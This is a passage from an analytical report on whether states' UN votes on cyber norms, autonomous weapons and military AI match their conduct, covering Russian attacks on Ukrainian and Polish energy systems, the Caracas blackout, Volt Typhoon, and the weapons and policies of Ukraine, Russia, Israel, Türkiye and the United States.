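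NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage. The hackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that companies used to file taxes. It spread automatically through their networks and made computers unusable, including those at banks, an airport and the monitoring system at Chernobyl. It also reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The attack on Ukraine was clearly deliberate, but the damage elsewhere may not have been, so even this case does not fully match the wording of the infrastructure norm.

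On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The network's customers included Ukraine's armed forces. The attack also cut off remote monitoring for about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept running. Russia could argue that a military communications link is a lawful target in war, but it would be harder to argue that about the German turbines, which the hackers may not have considered.

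In these cases, and in the Polish case below, foreign governments eventually blamed Russia, but some took much longer than others.

| Attack | Date | Foreign governments formally blamed Russia | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid | December 2015 | 2020 | More than four years |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 | Eight months |
| Viasat | February 2022 | May 2022 | Eleven weeks |
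| Poland's energy system | December 2025 | July 2026 | More than six months |

Ukraine accused Russia within days of the 2015 blackout, and security companies pointed to Russian hackers soon afterwards. But a cautious researcher who counted only formal attributions by foreign governments would have recorded none for Russia in 2016.

### Poland's wind farms

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the Ukrainian blackout, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million people. The attacks came during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

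The attackers broke into the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. They damaged the controllers' software and deleted files, and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but electricity production continued. At the heat and power plant, the attackers spent a long time inside the network, stealing information and gaining access to privileged accounts. They then tried to launch software that would have destroyed the plant's data, but the plant's security software blocked it, and customers kept their heating.

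This attack disrupted communications but did not cut anyone's power or heat, so a dataset that scores attacks by their effects would record it as a minor incident. The attempt matters more than the result for judging whether Russia follows the norm, since the attack failed because of Polish defences.

Investigators initially disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. But the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July Britain and the EU agreed with CERT Polska and blamed the FSB's Centre 16, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power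 grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026).

This disagreement hardly affects a table of states, because both groups work for Russia, but it matters a great deal for studying which agencies ignore the norms. The first report was also incomplete. After an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska disclosed that the attackers had hit a second heat and power plant. If a competent national team needed that long to find an attack it was already looking for, other countries have probably missed many.

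### The blackout in Caracas

The United States may have done something similar five days later. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas, and much of the city lost power. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise we have". Axios's *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and experts saw several signs of a military hacking operation. Officials briefed on the raid later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had caused the outages and disabled air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

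There is also evidence that physical damage helped cause the blackout. *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield) describes videos and photographs of serious damage at three or more substations. Venezuela's power company named two substations as severely damaged, in a statement quoted by the monitoring group Airwars (2026). *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, adds that the United States has bombs designed to short-circuit power grids and that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. Hacking probably played some part, given what the officials said, but nobody outside the American government can say how much of the blackout it caused.

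Usually the victim of an attack accuses a state that denies it. In Caracas the attacking side hinted that it was responsible, and outsiders found reasons to doubt it. Venezuela's account would not have settled the question, because Maduro had also blamed American hackers for a huge blackout in 2019 that most experts attributed to decaying infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines.

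Even if hackers did cut the power, the United States could deny breaching the infrastructure norm, since the norm covers only acts contrary to international law. The dispute would then be over whether the raid itself was lawful. A norm written this way adds little when states most want to attack a power grid, because they nearly always claim to be acting legally.

### Access without damage

Some of the most worrying intrusions have not damaged anything. In 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments exposed a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon inside American infrastructure. The following year American agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It was hard to notice because it used the administrative tools already on these systems instead of its own software. The agencies concluded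 that China was preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis or war, which China denies.

Volt Typhoon stole little of obvious value to spies, which supports the agencies' conclusion, but that conclusion is about what China might do later. Under the wording of the infrastructure norm, a state that has access to another's water system but has not used it has not damaged anything. China's record is therefore clean on damage but very bad on preparation.

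The United States appears to prepare in the same way. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, though Trump denied it. RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid. Governments on both sides of the 2018 votes seem to think that preparing to attack infrastructure is compatible with what they agreed in 2015.

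### Do the 2018 votes match the hacking?

The eight states named above as voting for or against Russia's 2018 resolution are all capable hackers, so they can serve as a rough sample of states able to disrupt civilian or government services in another country. Which of them can be said to have done so since the vote depends heavily on what counts as proof.

At least two governments have blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, Iran for a 2022 attack that shut down Albanian government services, and North Korea for ransomware at American hospitals. There appears to be no such joint accusation against the other five states. If we also count states' own claims and press reports citing officials, the list grows by three: the United States for Caracas, Israel for a 2020 attack that disrupted traffic at an Iranian port, and Ukraine, whose military intelligence service announced in 2023 that it had wiped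 the servers of Russia's tax authority. China and Britain are on neither list.

| Standard of proof | Voted yes and disrupted services | Voted no and disrupted services | Likelihood ratio of a yes vote for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more governments blame the state | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.2 |
| Press reports and own claims also count | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1.0 |

Under the strict standard, all three attackers voted yes but only one of the five restrained states did (a hit rate of 0.2), which would make support for Russia's resolution a strong warning sign. Under the looser standard, the vote does not distinguish restrained states from attackers. Neither result is very reliable, because the group is tiny and its members' hacking records were already well known when it was chosen. The strict standard is also biased, because the governments that publish joint accusations are mostly US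 allies and are unlikely to publish one against the United States.

The attacker's conflict with the victim explains these cases better than its vote does. Russia attacked Ukraine and a country that supports it, the United States was preparing to seize Venezuela's president, and Israel and Iran have been enemies for decades. Albania is a less obvious case, but it shelters an Iranian opposition group.

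### What the incident counts can show

Researchers have tried to replace such hand-picked cases with systematic lists. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tracks publicly known operations since 2005 that it believes states sponsored. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, or EuRepoC, covers incidents with a political dimension since 2000 and records who attributed each one and on what basis. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute dataset, by Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and colleagues, covers only pairs of rival states, and its second version runs from 2000 to 2020.

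All three lists contain more incidents per year after 2015 than before. This increase doesn't show that the norms failed, because the lists contain only operations that somebody discovered, disclosed and traced to a state. Suppose states carried out 100 operations in one year and 80 in a later one, and the share that became public rose from 20% to 40% as security companies improved. The recorded total would rise by 60%, from 20 to 32, even though states had carried out fewer operations.

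Secrecy can also hide a rise in state hacking. Volt Typhoon's earliest known intrusions were at least five years old when American agencies described them, so a researcher counting incidents in 2019 could not have included them. Because of such delays, the most recent years in any list of incidents are likely to be the least complete.

The lists also capture some countries' operations better than others'. In the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea account for about three quarters of suspected operations. These four do hack a great deal, but most of the companies that publish detailed investigations are American or European, with customers in the countries those four attack. An American operation inside a Chinese network is more likely to be revealed by a Chinese government statement, which outsiders find hard to check and often distrust.

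Most recorded incidents are espionage, which the norms do not prohibit. A better measure would be how often hackers have cut off a country's electricity, since a blackout is hard to hide. There are very few cases. Russian hackers did it in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022, and RUSI notes that they timed the 2022 outages to coincide with missile strikes. A blackout in Caracas may be another case. Many states seem able to get into foreign power grids, so they must usually be choosing not to turn them off.

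The norms probably don't explain this. Valeriano and Maness argued in *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities*, published in 2015 before the experts finished their report, that rival states were already using hacking with considerable restraint. Hacking's limited military usefulness is another explanation. Its effects are hard to control, and RUSI points out that a military that has already decided to attack can destroy a power station more reliably with a bomb. A cyberattack also tends to reveal the access that made it possible, so a government that wants to keep spying has a reason not to launch one.

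### Norms as a basis for blame

Supporters of the norms can reply that the right test is whether the norms help others judge a state's conduct, not whether they restrain it. The experts wrote in 2015 that norms let the international community assess what states are doing and what they intend. On this view, the norms are useful because they give victims and their allies an agreed standard to cite when they accuse a state. Russia can't dismiss that standard as a Western invention because its own expert accepted it.

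Governments have cited the UN norms when condemning cyberattacks. When the EU blamed Russia for the Viasat attack in 2022, it said the attack went against expectations set by all UN members, including Russia. Four months later the White House cited the norm on critical infrastructure when it condemned Iran's attack on Albania. Albania cut off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. The norm made these penalties easier to justify to other governments.

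It is harder to establish whether the norm was necessary. The EU and the United States impose sanctions under their own laws and could have done so without any UN text. Albania had reason to be angry about losing its public services, with or without a voluntary norm.

The penalties also haven't stopped the states that received them. The EU sanctioned a Russian military intelligence unit in July 2020 over NotPetya and attacks on Ukraine's grid. The Viasat attack came 19 months later, and the attack on Poland almost four years after that. In the earlier calculation, Western governments have raised p, the chance of getting caught, by attributing attacks faster. But k, the penalty, is small for a country already under heavy sanctions for invading its neighbour. The penalties may have deterred weaker states with more to lose, but a cancelled operation wouldn't appear in any dataset.

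The evidence for the norms would be stronger if governments cited them against allies. America's allies could have done so after the Caracas blackout, but none appears to have accused Washington of breaching the infrastructure norm. Likely reasons include loyalty and uncertainty about what caused the blackout.

If the norms do make open attacks riskier, states may hide their role instead of stopping. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegations at the Mechanism's July 2026 plenary said states, criminals and activist hackers were becoming harder to tell apart, and described the use of proxies that governments can disown. In October, Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation into groups linked to Moscow, whose attacks on Western water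 facilities, factories and food companies had burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires.

On 2 December a pro-Russian group called Matryoshka 424 took over the website where Kyiv's residents look up power cuts, while Russian strikes were causing long outages. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian state agency blamed Russian hackers. Nobody has shown publicly that the Russian government ordered the attack. Under the norms, Russia is responsible only if it knowingly supported the group or knowingly let it operate from Russian territory, and either would be very difficult for outsiders to prove.

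## How have states voted on autonomous weapons and military AI?

The General Assembly adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025, each with more than 150 votes in favour. States voted on reports and talks, and much of their disagreement was about where to hold the talks. None of the resolutions asked a government to give up or delay a weapon. But the votes divided states, unlike the consensus on cyber norms, and several governments changed their votes and explained why.

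### What the resolutions ask for

In 2023 the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to gather views on autonomous weapons and write a report. More than 73 countries contributed, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York to discuss the report, and 96 states attended them in May 2025.

The 2025 resolution asked for less in New York. The Assembly encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without specifying where or in what form. Stop Killer Robots criticises this as too modest in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution came closest to seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons when it called on the parties to the CCW, the treaty under which the Geneva talks are held, to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

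The same resolution contains one flat prohibition, in its preamble, where UN General Assembly members reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. But this was already the law, and each government judges for itself whether its weapons comply. A state could therefore vote for the resolution and deploy an autonomous weapon a month later without contradicting its vote.

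A yes vote on the landmine resolution was weak evidence of restraint, even though the resolution urges every state to join a ban. A yes vote on autonomous weapons is probably weaker evidence, because it doesn't express support for restraint.

### Four years of votes

| Vote | Result (yes-no-abstain) | States that voted no |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164-5-8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
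| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166-3-15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164-6-7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 result comes from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* and the 2026 total from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

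Yes votes in the General Assembly rose from 152 in December 2023 to 166 in December 2024, mostly because more states took part (184, up from 167). Human Rights Watch called the 166 votes a record and described support as growing. In committee, however, where 177 states voted each year, yes votes fell from 164 to 161 and abstentions rose from 8 to 13. The committee's yes votes fell again to 156 in 2025, then recovered to 163 in 2026.

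The Assembly's yes votes fell by only two between 2024 and 2025, but at least 12 states changed position. The United States and Burundi went from yes to no, Argentina from yes to abstention, and Israel from abstention to no. Eight other states that abstained in 2024 either voted yes or were absent in 2025.

| State | 2023, committee | 2024, Assembly | 2025, Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | No |
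| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| India | No | Abstained | Yes or absent (yes in committee) |

### When the text moves and the state does not

India went from no to abstention to yes in three years, but its explanations of vote don't suggest that it turned against autonomous weapons. It abstained in 2024 because it considered the CCW the right forum and the New York consultations a duplication, according to *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024), from its Permanent Mission to the UN. It also voted against a paragraph on the application of human rights law and international criminal law, which it thought were outside the committee's remit.

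A year later the sponsors had dropped both the consultations and the mention of criminal law. India voted yes and thanked them for trying to accommodate its concerns, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. India still abstained on the human rights paragraph, and in both years it used almost the same words about balancing military necessity against humanitarian needs. The sponsors had brought the text closer to India's position, but nothing in India's statements suggests that its view of the weapons had changed.

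Six eastern European states probably reacted to the text as well. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report, and abstained in 2024, when it added the New York consultations. Their reasons have to be inferred because Reaching Critical Will does not list any of them among the states that explained their 2024 votes, although the United States spoke for a group that may have included some of them.

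Five of the six states stopped abstaining in 2025, after the sponsors had removed the New York consultations, which suggests that they had objected to those talks. All six border Russia or Ukraine, so they may instead have wanted to keep a weapon that might help against a Russian attack. That explanation fits the timing less well, because the war continued through all three years. An objection to the talks doesn't explain why Poland kept abstaining. Poland had earlier joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles to clarify how existing law applies to these weapons, so it may have been wary of any step towards new law.

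Vote totals are hard to interpret because sponsors can win a larger majority by weakening the text, without any government changing its mind. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution contained no mandate to negotiate a treaty because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. A resolution with that mandate would have received fewer votes, but the vote would have shown more clearly which states supported negotiating a treaty.

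### The American switch

In the American case, the government changed. When the United States voted yes in 2023, its delegate said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding treaty and that the United States did not support a parallel process outside the CCW (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 28th meeting*, 2023). The United States voted yes again in 2024, even though that year's resolution set up talks in New York.

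The 2025 text should have been easier for the United States to accept, since it called for no new consultations and directed the work to the CCW. But it did mention future negotiations, which the United States had not wanted. The American delegation did not explain its no vote at the meeting where the committee voted.

The United States did explain its vote against a broader resolution on military AI in the same session. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the delegation's warning about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" and links it to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. The new administration's opposition to UN rules on AI in general is a more likely reason for the switch than a new view of autonomous weapons, because the previous administration had also opposed a treaty.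 The explanation the United States gave with its yes vote in 2023 was therefore a better guide to its policy than the vote itself.

A state can vote no or abstain without having a weapon to protect, as Argentina and Burundi show. Argentina voted yes in 2024 and abstained in 2025, the year the United States switched its vote. In December 2025 it also joined the United States in opposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which only three states opposed. Its government has aligned itself closely with Trump, which probably explains the abstention better than any Argentine weapons programme does. Burundi's reasons are harder to guess, because it voted with both the United States and Russia, but few forecasters would expect it to build advanced autonomous weapons.

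### What the other opponents object to

Russia has voted no every year and has been unusually direct about its reasons. In 2023 its delegate opposed any binding treaty on autonomous weapons and any moratorium on developing or using them. He argued that such weapons can be more efficient than human operators and make fewer mistakes. The Russian delegation repeated most of this in 2025 and added that states should not impose "artificial bans". Russia's no votes do reflect opposition to limits on the weapons themselves, though this is clear only from its explanations.

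Israel objected more narrowly in 2025. Its delegate said the new wording insinuated that the Geneva talks would lead to a legal framework, which the experts' mandate did not provide for. Other states also had doubts about the wording. Of the 11 paragraphs the committee voted on separately that day, the one on future negotiations met the most resistance, with 135 votes in favour, 5 against and 13 abstentions.

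When Iran abstained in 2023, its delegate said the text did not clearly define the weapons. He also objected to a reference to an event that had excluded some states. An abstention for the second reason would be unrelated to Iran's weapons.

China has abstained throughout, including on the whole 2025 resolution and on each of the 11 paragraphs. Its delegate complained that the sponsors had left out lethality and so covered too many weapons. But he also said that states should agree on a definition and then negotiate a legally binding treaty. The United States, by contrast, opposed such a treaty while voting yes.

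That endorsement may commit China to very little, because China has defined lethal autonomous weapons narrowly. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that such a weapon was one that, among other things, nobody could stop once it had started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so a ban on it would leave nearly all real programmes untouched. China's statement is still more informative than its abstention, because it identifies the issue that would decide whether a negotiation with China succeeded.

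### The Geneva talks of 2026

Agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty is a more serious step than voting for a General Assembly resolution, because the treaty could restrict a government's own armed forces. In 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. From 2024, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands worked on a single draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 countries said in a statement delivered by Brazil that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. A year later, more than 70 states supported using the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work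 at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Like the consensus on cyber norms, the agreement does not show which governments were willing and which were reluctant.

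The CCW's members disagreed over how to regulate autonomous weapons when they met in Geneva in November for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered the weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

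The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It is a step forward in that the experts can now draft a complete instrument, whereas their previous mandate covered only the elements of one. But any of the 128 parties can still refuse to make it binding, and Russia has rejected a binding treaty since at least 2023. A CCW protocol by the end of 2028 looks unlikely because both Russia and the United States would have to change their positions.

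Supporters could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could also ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such a vote would be a much better test of governments' intentions than any vote on autonomous weapons so far.

### From 163 states to 98

Halfway through the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one.

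| Position | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the resolution in committee | October 2026 | 163 |
| Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one | November 2026 | 98 |
| Backed the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiations | September 2026 | More than 70 |

At least 35 of the 163 states that voted yes had no say in the CCW's decision a few weeks later, because the CCW has only 128 parties. The difference between the 163 yes-voters and the campaign's 98 states therefore doesn't show that 65 states balked at a treaty. If the campaign counted only parties, its 98 states were 77% of those that could take part in the decision, while the yes-voters were 84% of the UN's members, so the fall in support was fairly small by this measure.

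The difference between the two counts is therefore a poor measure of how many governments were insincere. But that difference and, more directly, the American votes of 2023 and 2024 show that a yes vote cannot be counted as support for a treaty. Which states are missing from the 98 matters more than how many, because a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind some of the most capable armed forces.

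The committee vote also barely reflected states' growing willingness to negotiate. Between the autumns of 2025 and 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the Geneva draft rose from 42 to more than 70, while yes votes in committee rose only from 156 to 163. Most of the states that became ready to negotiate must have been voting yes already, so their votes could not show the change.

Sponsorship is a more selective measure of support than voting. Thirty states co-sponsored Austria's 2025 resolution, including Brazil, Mexico, Switzerland and the Philippines, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council did. A forecaster looking for likely founding members of a treaty would do better to start with this list than with the 164 states that voted yes.

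Even the count of 98 is based mostly on what governments have said. A government risks little by supporting a treaty that Russia and the United States are certain to block, since it will not have to sign anything. Support would be much harder to maintain if the supporters began negotiating on their own, and some of the 98 would probably then decide that they wanted the great powers to take part after all.

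### Military AI in general

Since 2024 the Assembly has also voted on resolutions covering all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. It adopted the first by 159 votes to 2 and the second by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. The 2025 resolution provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva.

Yes votes rose by eight even though the United States moved from yes to no. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, according to the United Nations. China, Poland and Türkiye, which abstained on autonomous weapons the same day, did not vote no or abstain on this text. This is some evidence that they objected to something specific in the autonomous weapons text rather than to any UN discussion of military AI.

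The military AI resolution is even less useful than the autonomous weapons one for predicting what states will deploy. Almost every modern army uses some AI or plans to, and attending three days of talks about the opportunities and risks does not limit how much of it a government can buy.

### Who should control nuclear weapons?

The Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, also from December 2025, came closer to regulating conduct. Its opening paragraph, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.

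This text passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it. The French, British and American votes do not by themselves show that the three governments wanted to let software decide on a nuclear launch.

However, in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration could depart from Biden's policy, but a vote against a UN resolution is poor evidence that it has. France had no such change of president.

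The three governments more likely objected to the Assembly making demands about their nuclear command systems, or to the link with eliminating nuclear weapons. They often act together against texts of this kind. According to Reaching Critical Will, they gave joint explanations of vote on 13 First Committee drafts in 2024, including those on the treaty banning nuclear weapons and on the humanitarian consequences of using them. Their no votes here, like other habitual no votes, are very little evidence of their plans for AI.

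Most of the votes against the resolution came from states it would affect. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, compared with three of the other 184 UN members. Most of the 118 supporters have no nuclear weapons, so their support is not evidence of restraint.

France's 2022 declaration is therefore better evidence than its 2025 vote for forecasting whether it will keep a person in charge of a nuclear launch, because the declaration addresses that question directly. But the declaration is only a promise, and no outsider can inspect the French command system to check it.

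## What have the same states built and used?

States on every side of the UN votes have weapons that can find or follow targets without an operator. Britain, Germany and South Korea voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons while making or buying such systems. India has voted no, abstained and voted yes at different times, and has kept its loitering munitions throughout. People outside the armed forces usually can't tell how often these weapons attack without a person's approval.

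### What counts as autonomous

Autonomy is mostly a software setting. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval on one flight and attack without it on the next. Investigators who recover the wreck may identify the processor, but they can rarely tell which mode the drone was flying in. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about what these systems can do and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat, according to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

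Loose vocabulary makes this worse. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes drones in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars as autonomous weapons, although people fly most of them by remote control. The Associated Press's more careful report on the Geneva talks of November 2026 cites activists who say that drones that can strike independently have appeared in "some select instances", without a widespread rollout. The phrase "human in the loop" is also imprecise. It once implied hands-on remote control, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that it now also covers a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

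Four kinds of system need separating:

- **Defensive systems.** Guns and missiles such as the American Phalanx, in service since about 1980, detect incoming missiles and can fire at them automatically, because people react too slowly.
- **Loitering munitions.** These circle over an area and then crash into a target. In some models an operator chooses the target, and in others the munition can choose it.
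- **Drones with autonomous final approach.** An operator marks a target on a video feed, and software steers the drone for the last stretch, usually because jamming would cut the radio link.
- **Targeting software.** It suggests people or buildings to attack, and officers decide whether to strike.

Phalanx in its automatic mode and some loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons because nobody has to approve the target. A drone that follows a tank its operator has marked doesn't count, at least until the software switches to another tank. Software that suggests targets isn't a weapon, though an officer who approves its suggestions in a few seconds may contribute very little to the decision.

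### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has used drones on a large scale that fly their final approach autonomously, because Russian jamming often cuts the link to the operator just before impact. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Few armies at war would give up an improvement that large because of a resolution about talks.

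There is less evidence that Ukrainian drones choose their own targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as one battlefield where autonomous weapons are now in use. The campaign wants a treaty, and its description may include drones whose operators still pick the target. Ukrainian officials generally say that a person decides to kill. But in 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". It seems safest to conclude that Ukrainian drones routinely fly their final approach autonomously but rarely select targets independently.

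Russia's best-known example is the Lancet, a loitering munition with an Nvidia processor that lets it track targets on its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, singled it out as particularly hard to defend against. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself, not only track them. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and the computer hardware the service found in the wreckage would be consistent with it but would not prove it.

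Russia's declared opposition to limits on these weapons fits its weapons programme. Ukraine has voted less consistently, but the two armies have adopted similar technology because each has to fly through the other's jamming.

### Israel and Türkiye

Since the 1990s, Israel has had the Harpy, a loitering munition that meets most definitions of an autonomous weapon. It can find and destroy radars whose exact locations its operators did not know before launch, by homing in on their signals, which are much easier to recognise than a soldier or a car. Newer Israeli munitions, such as the Spike Firefly and the Rotem L, are built for fighting in cities. There is no public confirmation that Israel has used them there without an operator choosing the target.

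In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli targeting software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the magazine is right, Israel could still truthfully say that people made every decision, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender.

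Türkiye makes the Kargu-2, the weapon most often cited as the first to have hunted humans by itself. It is a small drone that can reportedly pick out individuals by facial recognition. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that munitions of this type had pursued retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had done so, and the manufacturer, STM, says an operator must approve each attack. There is good evidence that the drone was deployed in Libya, but not that it killed anyone there autonomously. Türkiye does not appear to have published a national rule on whether its forces may use the drone without that approval.

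### The American directive

The United States has published more of its policy than any other major developer. Its central document is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

The directive does not require a person to control every strike, though many people assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Anyone who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

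The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), called "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities and made it easier for the United States to keep developing and acquiring the weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association also thought the clearer procedure was meant partly to signal that projects could go ahead, since project managers would now know which criteria they had to meet.

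Whether a weapon needs senior review depends heavily on the directive's definitions. The directive does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, and it classes a missile as semi-autonomous if people have identified the target. A drone that flies the last few hundred metres towards a tank its operator marked would probably also be semi-autonomous, and so would not need the review. Breaking Defense (2023) found it unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through that review. If none had, that would reflect the definitions at least as much as the weapons in the arsenal.

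A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due in early September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. CSIS wants a wider definition that treats the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it as one weapon system, which could bring targeting software under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest revision. In a letter from Congress, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting civilians or friendly forces.

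### What the United States has fielded

Confirmed American use is mostly defensive. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the destroyer *Gravely* reportedly shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship. The United States also uses software to help find and rank targets. Stop Killer Robots cites press reports linking military AI in American operations in Iran to serious harm to civilians. Those reports concern people acting on a computer's output, but don't establish how much those people checked it.

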